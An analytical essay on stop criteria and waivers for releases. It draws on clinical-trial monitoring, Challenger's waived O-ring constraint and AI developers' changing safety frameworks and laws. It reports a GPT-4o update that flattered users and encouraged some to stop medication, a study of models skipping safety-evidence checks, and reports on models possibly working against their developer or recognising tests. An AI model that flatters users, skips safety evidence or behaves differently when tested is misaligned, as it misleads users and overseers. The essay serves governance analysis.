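*Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a typical committee, with two doctors and a statistician who work in other hospitals or departments. They meet after 40, 100 and 200 patients have completed the trial. The researchers running the trial learn only whether the committee recommends continuing. If they knew the results, they might recruit or treat patients differently.

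An AI company could do the same with a release test. A committee could report only a pass or a fail until the attempt was over, so that the release team couldn't train the agent on the tasks it had failed. The committee could then give the team the details so it could make repairs, and retire the tasks.

Most of these committees can only advise. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes the plan for a trial in people whose bowel cancer has spread within the abdomen. The trial is supposed to end after the first 80 patients if fewer than half of those in the experimental group have had the complete operation, but a steering committee of the trial's own researchers makes the final decision. They can overrule the monitoring committee's advice, but they must send it to an ethics committee and report any part they don't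 follow.

No public register shows how often sponsors overrule their committees. Teerenstra (2025), in a presentation for statisticians in the drug industry, recommends settling a lasting disagreement in a closed session. There, the committee meets with outside experts and with senior people from the sponsor who can make the decision but don't work on the trial. The group then presents a common decision, because an open dispute could damage the trial. This makes it hard for anyone else to learn how often sponsors and committees disagree.

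Disputes occasionally become public. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. The monitoring committee told the company and US health officials that the figure might rest on outdated data, and the officials published its concern. Within days, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%. The committee had no power over the announcement, but it had seen the data and could take its concern to someone outside the company.

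Independence has a drawback when few outsiders understand the product. Teerenstra notes that early drug trials may need the sponsor's knowledge to monitor safety, so some committee members may come from the company, as long as enough are independent. The group then goes by another name, such as a safety committee. An AI company releasing a new kind of agent is probably in this position. It could put one or two of its own engineers on the committee, but it shouldn't then call the committee independent.

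### What registration can and can't do

Registering a trial means publicly recording its plan, including the main measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can pick whichever came out best. Suppose a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that it looks beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%.

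*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease, so almost half might have reported a success if their researchers had been free to switch to that measure.

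Registration may not explain the whole fall, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that it was the cause. They checked whether the later trials had tested new treatments against stronger alternatives, but the share using a placebo was about the same (60% before and 64% after). They could not rule out two other explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

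In their tables, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. So the choice of measure doesn't explain the fall, even though the earlier trials more often measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than the death rate.

The timing fits the registration explanation less well. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. Registration could have prevented only changes after that point. The later trials' success rate was also low even compared with other large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials in many fields favoured the treatment on the main measure.

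Registration doesn't stop researchers from changing their measures. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared new trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 of 67 had discrepancies that called for a correction. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, in total, the trial researchers had left out 354 measures they had planned to report and added 357 new ones without saying so. These counts include minor measures as well as main ones, so many of the changes may have been harmless.

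Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The journals had publicly endorsed the reporting rules that these trials broke. In a companion paper, Goldacre's team analysed the trial researchers' replies, some of which defended choosing measures after a trial had begun. Outsiders could detect the changes because there was a public record, but volunteers had to do the checking and had no power to make anyone correct a paper.

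An AI company can register a stop criterion by publishing it with a date before testing begins. If the wording would help an attacker, the company can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the code, which will not match if the company has changed even one word. An outsider still has to make the comparison, and someone has to be able to hold the release if the wording has changed.

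### The launch constraint on the shuttle's seals

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had burned through.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an earlier space shuttle flight and found that the first O-ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed and that the backup had begun to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction that applied until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger's final flight.

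The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that the senior managers who approved launches had not known about the constraint or the six waivers. NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, but no system made sure they did. Mulloy had imposed the constraint, judged whether each flight met it and granted the waivers.

The constraint was on the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, between two sections of the rocket. The Presidential Commission found no similar constraint in the file on that joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out to Mulloy that the damage had proved the engineers' analysis of the nozzle joint wrong, so they should have doubted their analysis of the field joint too. NASA kept flying partly because of a leak test at higher pressure. That test could blow holes in the putty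 that shielded the rings, and after NASA introduced it for the nozzle joint, 88% of flights showed erosion or escaping gas.

Each safe flight after a waiver made the next waiver easier to justify, but safe flights were weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew. The calculation used for a clean run of test tasks still leaves a risk of disaster of up to about 12% per flight after that record. An AI company that has released three models under waivers without an incident has even less evidence about the risk of the fourth.

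### The night before the launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned on 27 January that the next morning would be extremely cold. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber springs back slowly. In a laboratory test, a ring that lost contact with the metal regained it after 2.4 seconds at 75°F but had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F.

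In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

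Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove this. Boisjoly had no numbers when someone asked him to quantify the danger, and one earlier booster had leaked some gas in warm weather, which made the effect of cold look less certain. The same evidence would have been enough to delay the launch if Thiokol had still had to prove that it was ready.

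Mulloy had objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the day before a launch. His objection has some merit, but a late change that stops a launch is usually far less dangerous than one that allows it. Thiokol had first suggested that day waiting until noon or the afternoon.

NASA had no written temperature limit for the joint, so Mulloy concluded that he needed no waiver and did not have to tell the managers above his own boss. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that NASA would not have launched if the criteria had included the 53-degree limit. With a written limit, NASA might still have issued a seventh routine waiver, or people who had not heard the argument might have heard it.

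### Mistake or misconduct?

The commission concluded that the waivers had come at the expense of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but after working through NASA's records she concluded that the managers had followed the rules. Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that a launch constraint at NASA guaranteed an extra review but did not by itself halt flights, and that a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. She attributes the accident to "mistake, not misconduct".

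Vaughan argues that NASA came to accept the damage step by step, a process she named the normalization of deviance. Engineers found an eroded ring, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, their judgment became the standard for later damage. The engineers who opposed the final launch had helped write the earlier assessments. Information was also lost as it moved up through the levels of review. Day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

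Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but objects that people can follow every rule and still do wrong. Vaughan had less access to what happened inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records show. Meiksins also suspects that Thiokol gave way partly because NASA was its customer, as the commission also concluded.

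Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, is much harsher. He argues that calling the decision a mistake hides the choices people made, such as not telling the astronauts about the engineers' warnings. He thinks managers should have passed on those warnings even if the rules didn't require it. He also repeats the argument of the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, that any burning of the rings meant the design had failed, because engineers had not designed them to burn at all. The engineers had instead taken comfort from a ring that burned only a third of the way through, as if this left a safety factor of three.

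Allinson is right that people could have chosen differently that night, and Vaughan's evidence about the earlier waivers is hard to dismiss. Her account is more worrying for anyone writing a stop criterion, because the failure she describes can happen without dishonest managers. If a constraint only ever led to a review, NASA had no stop criterion for the seals, even though the word "constraint" suggested that it did. Replacing the people involved would not have been enough. The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, and Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that investigators again found managers and engineers had come to treat the damage as normal.

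### Dividing the work in an AI company

The invented company has already given different people the jobs that Mulloy combined, but its board could still grant a waiver for every release. The company can add three conditions on waivers. Each waiver covers only one version of the agent. The first page of each request must list every earlier waiver of the same criterion, with any damage or near misses that followed. The absence of harm after an earlier waiver doesn't count as a reason to grant another. If the board still keeps granting waivers, either the criterion is wrong and the company should revise it openly, or the agent isn't safe enough and the company is ignoring its own test.

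The company should publish the criterion, or its hash, before testing starts. It should publish the result and any waiver no later than the day of release, so that customers can consider them before installing the agent. Details that would help an attacker can go to an outside reviewer instead. Promising to publish also discourages poorly justified waivers, because managers know they will have to write down a reason that customers will read.

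Protecting people who disagree takes more than encouraging them to speak. Boisjoly warned his managers in writing six months before the Challenger accident and argued against the launch the night before, but he had no power to stop it. Vaughan quotes another engineer who regretted not doing more to stop it but explained that "I'm not of that grade structure". In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce (2013) criticise training that urges junior staff to challenge their superiors but leaves the superiors' power unchanged. For example, a trainee surgeon who questions a senior colleague in the operating theatre still needs that colleague's letter of recommendation.

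The invented company could therefore let any member of the project call a hold of two working days by writing down a specific danger. The people deciding would receive the objection in the objector's own words, and someone other than the release manager would handle the objector's pay and promotion. Each hold loses 0.008. An objection that reveals the risk to be 2% prevents an expected loss of 1, so the holds are worthwhile as long as more than one objection in 125 turns out to be right in this way. The company would still need to limit repeated holds over the same point, or one determined opponent could block a release indefinitely.

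### When a language model prepares the decision

Companies now use language models to gather and summarise evidence, so a release paper may leave out a problem because the model never looked for it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models 900 invented deployment decisions in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Each model could deploy at once or inspect safety evidence first, which often meant losing points. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting scored zero.

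When the evidence was available in a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and the older o3 48%. The models inspected more often when a possible problem was severe, but its probability made surprisingly little difference. If every undetected problem caused a failure, inspecting would gain 150 points times the probability of a problem, minus the points deducted for inspecting. With a 30-point deduction, a model should skip the inspection when the probability is 10% and inspect when it is 70%. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points.

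Losing points for inspecting had a much larger effect. On 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so lost no points and created no further duties. When inspecting meant losing 60 points, the rate fell to between 18% and 72%. Models that found a problem serious enough to require a halt usually made the right decision, from 88% of the time for o3 to 100% for the two Claude models.

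These were points in a game, and a model preparing a real release paper may behave differently. Still, a company can avoid the problem by putting the test results and incident logs in the file, rather than letting the model decide whether they are worth retrieving. A person should also check which records the model opened.

### Who should be able to grant a waiver

Four kinds of decision-maker could hold the power to waive a criterion.

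| Decision-maker | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of the board | It can overrule the chief executive and is responsible for the whole company | It answers to owners who want revenue, and sees mostly what managers show it |
| An internal safety officer | The officer knows the agent and can act within hours | The company controls the officer's pay, and the officer may have approved the safeguards in question |
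| An outside reviewer | A reviewer has less at stake in the launch and can compare several companies | The company often chooses the reviewer, pays the fee and limits access |
| A government body | It can bind every company and represents people outside the company who could be harmed | It may be slow, lack expertise or come under political pressure |

The experiments on failing products support giving the decision to somebody new rather than to a safety officer who has worked on the agent for months. That officer can still impose a hold, as long as people with less invested in the agent decide whether to lift it.

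A board committee can easily end up with only two pages and ten minutes, as NASA's top managers did, so it should at least hear directly from the testers and from anybody who objected. An outside reviewer can read only the logs the company provides, and METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions suggests that even when a reviewer has extensive access, the public may have little to check.

Only a government body can require every company to meet the same criterion. A company that holds back a model then doesn't fall behind a less careful rival, which removes one of the strongest arguments for a waiver. The government may be too cautious, though, because officials can expect more public blame for approving a harmful agent than for holding back a safe one. National rules also leave foreign rivals free to deploy their models.

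The invented company could require two approvals, one from a board committee and one from an outside reviewer. Suppose each would wrongly approve 20% of bad requests and wrongly refuse 20% of good ones. If they judge independently, only 4% of bad requests get through, but the company also loses 36% of the good ones. That is a reasonable trade when a wrong release does far more harm than a delay. But if both read the same summary from the release manager, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second approval adds little. The company therefore gives the reviewer the full logs and asks for a written opinion before the board committee meets.

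## What AI developers have committed to

An AI developer's framework has to cover models that nobody has built yet, so its criteria are harder to write precisely than the invented company's criterion, which covered one agent and one launch date. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and developers have revised theirs several times since, often as their models came close to a threshold.

### The current frameworks as stop criteria

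Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. OpenAI judged its model Astra by its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table covers Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind's general rule.

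| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | How far AI speeds up AI research | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Dangerous abilities in several fields, such as cyberattacks and AI research |
| Threshold | "Double the rate of progress", or AI that can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers | New attacks "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step" | A written description of each "critical capability level" |
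| Measurement | The company's judgment, without "highly specific advance detail" on tests | Tests and other evidence, which an internal advisory group reviews | Regular tests meant to give a warning before the model reaches the level |
| Consequence | Work on security, monitoring and alignment. Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" | A response plan, which may put release or development on hold |
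| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" | Leadership "can approve or reject" the group's advice, and a board committee oversees it | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Waiver | None for the stricter industry-wide standards, because Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers do the same |

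None of these criteria includes a probability of catastrophe at which the company would stop. Anthropic's threshold comes closest to a number. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. An 81-fold gain in one year would be double the normal rate, because it would normally take two years (9 × 9). Someone still has to estimate what the rate would have been without AI, and METR's estimate for Anthropic left room for disagreement.

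Anthropic also recommends that at each threshold, developers across the industry should make a "strong argument" that their model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the invented company's "no release unless" rule does, but Anthropic offers it as an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic says it can't guarantee a level of safety for its own most advanced models, and it acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a risk assessment good.

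Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar combination of jobs at NASA before the Challenger accident. Anthropic has more checks than NASA had. At least 200 employees see the complete risk assessments, an outside firm reviews each year whether the company followed its procedures, and the board approves changes to the policy. But the board normally learns of a decision about a model only after the chief executive and the officer have made it.

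### How Anthropic's pause disappeared

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. ASL-4 and above were largely undefined. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if it could not meet the requirements of the relevant level. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

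Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. If a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" because its own model would then add little risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

The same revision loosened the rules on testing. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one field, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety buffer the policy mentioned, a sixfold increase in the scale of training. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed buffer. Anthropic's reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and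 nobody could calculate the buffer reliably. But the company changed the rules after failing to meet them, and it also judged for itself whether its lapses mattered.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Previously, it had excluded only those working for a foreign state. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that criminals would be more likely to get round the misuse filters. It first used the ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

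The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed a capability threshold just as its staff were finding it hard to say whether a model had crossed it. On February 10, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one for AI research. It did not use the change to avoid the work, because it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

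Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also dropped the pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, such as security against most state-backed hackers, into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explained that a single company might be unable to meet some of the later requirements. For example, RAND considers security against the most capable states' highest-priority operations "currently not possible".

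Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. To cross it, a model now has to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, whereas before it only had to help an expert team significantly. The weapon now only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19, not far worse. In July, Anthropic decided that a model does not meet the research threshold if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, because progress would then be steady, not accelerating.

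The new wording may well describe the dangers better. But a threshold can change a lot in five months and keep the same name, so outsiders need the old wording as well as the new. Anthropic publishes both, along with a log of the changes.

### What Anthropic offers instead

Under version 3.4, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

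Both conditions are hard to meet. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The second condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each of four careful rivals, its chance of getting it for all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

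The old exception for rivals and the new commitments would give similar results if everyone knew what rivals were doing, but often nobody does. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as starting from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless, and the new one as starting lower, with Anthropic raising its protections if competitors are careful or far behind. When the evidence is unclear, the default is now to go ahead rather than to keep the safeguards. The same reversal in the burden of proof would have let the invented agent pass with six serious unauthorised actions.

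Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In each one, it assesses the overall risk from its public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

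Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the risk that the company's models might work against it. Much like a safety case, the report makes separate claims that readers can challenge one by one. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, another is that serious unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and others are that the company would probably limit the damage if it was wrong. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

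A Risk Report doesn't work as a go/no-go point, because Anthropic doesn't tie it to a particular release. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so the public may learn of those risks after staff have started using it. The policy requires outside review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In the second case, the reviewer has 30 days to comment and may finish after the board has seen the report. The invented company, by contrast, gets its reviewer's opinion before the board committee meets.

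The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment and other protections. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal set in February to build a system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal early, based on its own comparison. The goal specified a result, a way to measure it and a date, but missing it would not have stopped anything.

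### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking its safeguards into account. The company could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two levels of ability, High and Critical. It does not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model must also have such safeguards during development. OpenAI also committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. This commitment would halt development, but OpenAI could end the halt by specifying those safeguards itself.

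The 2025 version also lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is a better waiver than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it includes a minimum that a critic can check, though OpenAI still decides whether it has met the conditions.

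Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The monitoring OpenAI introduced uses about 20% more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reconsidered its rules when a model approached a threshold, but the changes it has published since then mostly add ways to stop.

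OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published in September, are the most detailed of these commitments. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Before starting or continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training team explains how it has trained the model to behave, isolated it and arranged to monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The file goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.

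Individual vetoes make approval much harder than a majority vote would. If three independent reviewers each made mistakes 20% of the time, as the invented company's two approvers do, they would let 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the dangerous runs go ahead, but they would also block 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the safe ones. OpenAI's reviewers are less independent because they all read the same file, but the dissent report gives them a second account of the evidence.

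Bu also reports that training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This follows the lesson of the automatic sale orders, since ignoring an alert leads to a stop. But acknowledging an alert takes much less effort than resolving it, and once someone has acknowledged it, the decision returns to people who may want the run to continue. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines a safety case.

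In November, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews match the go/no-go points better than a single review before launch. OpenAI's leaders still make most decisions. The board's safety committee can halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the company.

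### The dispute over the dropped pause

Anthropic says it dropped its commitment mainly because pausing alone could make the world less safe, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that the old policy already dealt with it. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival was crossing a threshold without them. Now Anthropic may cross a threshold first, even if its own model adds more than a little risk.

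The argument about rivals therefore supports an exception to the pause, but it can't by itself justify removing the pause. For that, Anthropic also needs to argue that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold when the admission would be expensive. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications. If declaring a threshold crossed would stop the company's main business, the staff who judge the evidence will look hard for reasons to conclude that it hasn't been crossed.

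That describes the temptation well, but Anthropic could also have addressed it by letting an outsider judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it reduced the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed, and its own executives still make the judgment. The temptation remains under the new policy, since calling a model "highly capable" can lead to a delay or an outside review.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, objects to binding commitments more broadly because developers wrote them before they knew which safeguards would matter, and then felt obliged to work on what the policy required instead of what would reduce risk most. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that people should judge each change on its merits: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected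 people to treat every later change with suspicion.

Karnofsky is right that a company shouldn't be stuck with a bad rule, but the people who decide whether a rule is bad also want to release the model. The invented company's safeguard was to make any change on the record and before the results were in. Anthropic did the first part well, with a public explanation and a log of changes. As for timing, no model had formally triggered a pause, but the company had already seen a series of results close to its thresholds. Anthropic also changed what happens when a threshold is crossed, and new knowledge about measurement has less bearing on that than on which test to use.

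Critics go further and argue that a stop criterion was never real if the developer drops it when it begins to apply. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but its staff had often presented the commitment to pause as firm. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one participant cited an earlier description of such policies, which promised delay "if needed". They thought it would have been odd for this to mean that a company would delay only if others did too.

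Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, partly accepts the criticism. He told critics that the company and many of its staff had made the old commitments sound more binding than they were, and called this poor judgment. He also said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, over a year before the public heard of it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise.

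A commitment that a company would drop under pressure can do harm before the company drops it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argues that Anthropic's staff used its commitment to pause to recruit people worried about safety and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. If so, the commitment worked like the breakable limits in the betting experiments, which made people as willing to bet as unbreakable limits did. Some people may have joined Anthropic, or accepted weaker regulation, because they thought the company would stop.

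Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build stronger filters against biological and chemical weapons, because staff treated the filters as requirements for a launch. Mowshowitz makes the same point in defence of commitments, and doubts that a list of goals will create as much pressure. So the commitment to pause may have been worth keeping for its effect on preparation, even if Anthropic would probably not have paused in the end. The Roadmap's early results show that the company can meet goals it chose as achievable, but not whether it would build something expensive that it could launch without.

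Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more positively. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep, and they value Risk Reports because no other developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and they suggest further commitments it could make whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability. Mowshowitz also prefers an open change to a quiet one. He concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

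Both also feared that other companies would copy the retreat. OpenAI's guidelines from September suggest otherwise, but OpenAI wrote them after its own models had broken into outside systems, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's influence. OpenAI had also adopted its provision on competitors ten months before version 3.0. By the end of 2026, both companies were asking for common rules. Amodei published principles for legislation in November, which partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company blaming its rivals' behaviour should campaign harder for regulation. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to require every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed limits. OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

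On balance, the critics have the better argument about the pause itself. Anthropic had good reasons to rewrite its thresholds and to admit that it might not stop alone. It could have done both while keeping a pause as the default and allowing exceptions only if its board granted them publicly. Williams and Freund object that this would tempt the company to argue that its own release adds little risk, but the same objection applies to version 3.4, which lets Anthropic make that argument in a Risk Report.

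### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice require or expect large developers to publish or submit a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires a new or updated framework every year (Aesop Academy, 2026). Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking their own framework. Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them, so a company that never promised to stop can continue without breaking this law.

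In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

The European Code comes closest to requiring developers to stop. Developers who sign it agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to reduce those risks or hold the model back. But they define "acceptable" themselves. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act behind the Code is binding, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Officials have to decide to use that power, so it isn't a criterion that stops a release automatically.

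These laws also don't necessarily cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. OpenAI also has a separate document for the Californian and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 and which is distinct from its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models its staff use. OpenAI's new vetoes apply to the decision to continue training, which still depends mainly on rules the company can change.

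## What happened when criteria met real releases

Developers can rewrite their frameworks, so their decisions about finished models show more than the text does. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained five decisions, made between April 2025 and November 2026, in enough detail to compare each with the criteria that existed beforehand. We can also ask what a premortem or a better criterion might have changed, although hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were.

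### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, praising poor business ideas and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattering users, but the company had no release test for flattery. According to its 2 May review, the update had done well on the usual tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

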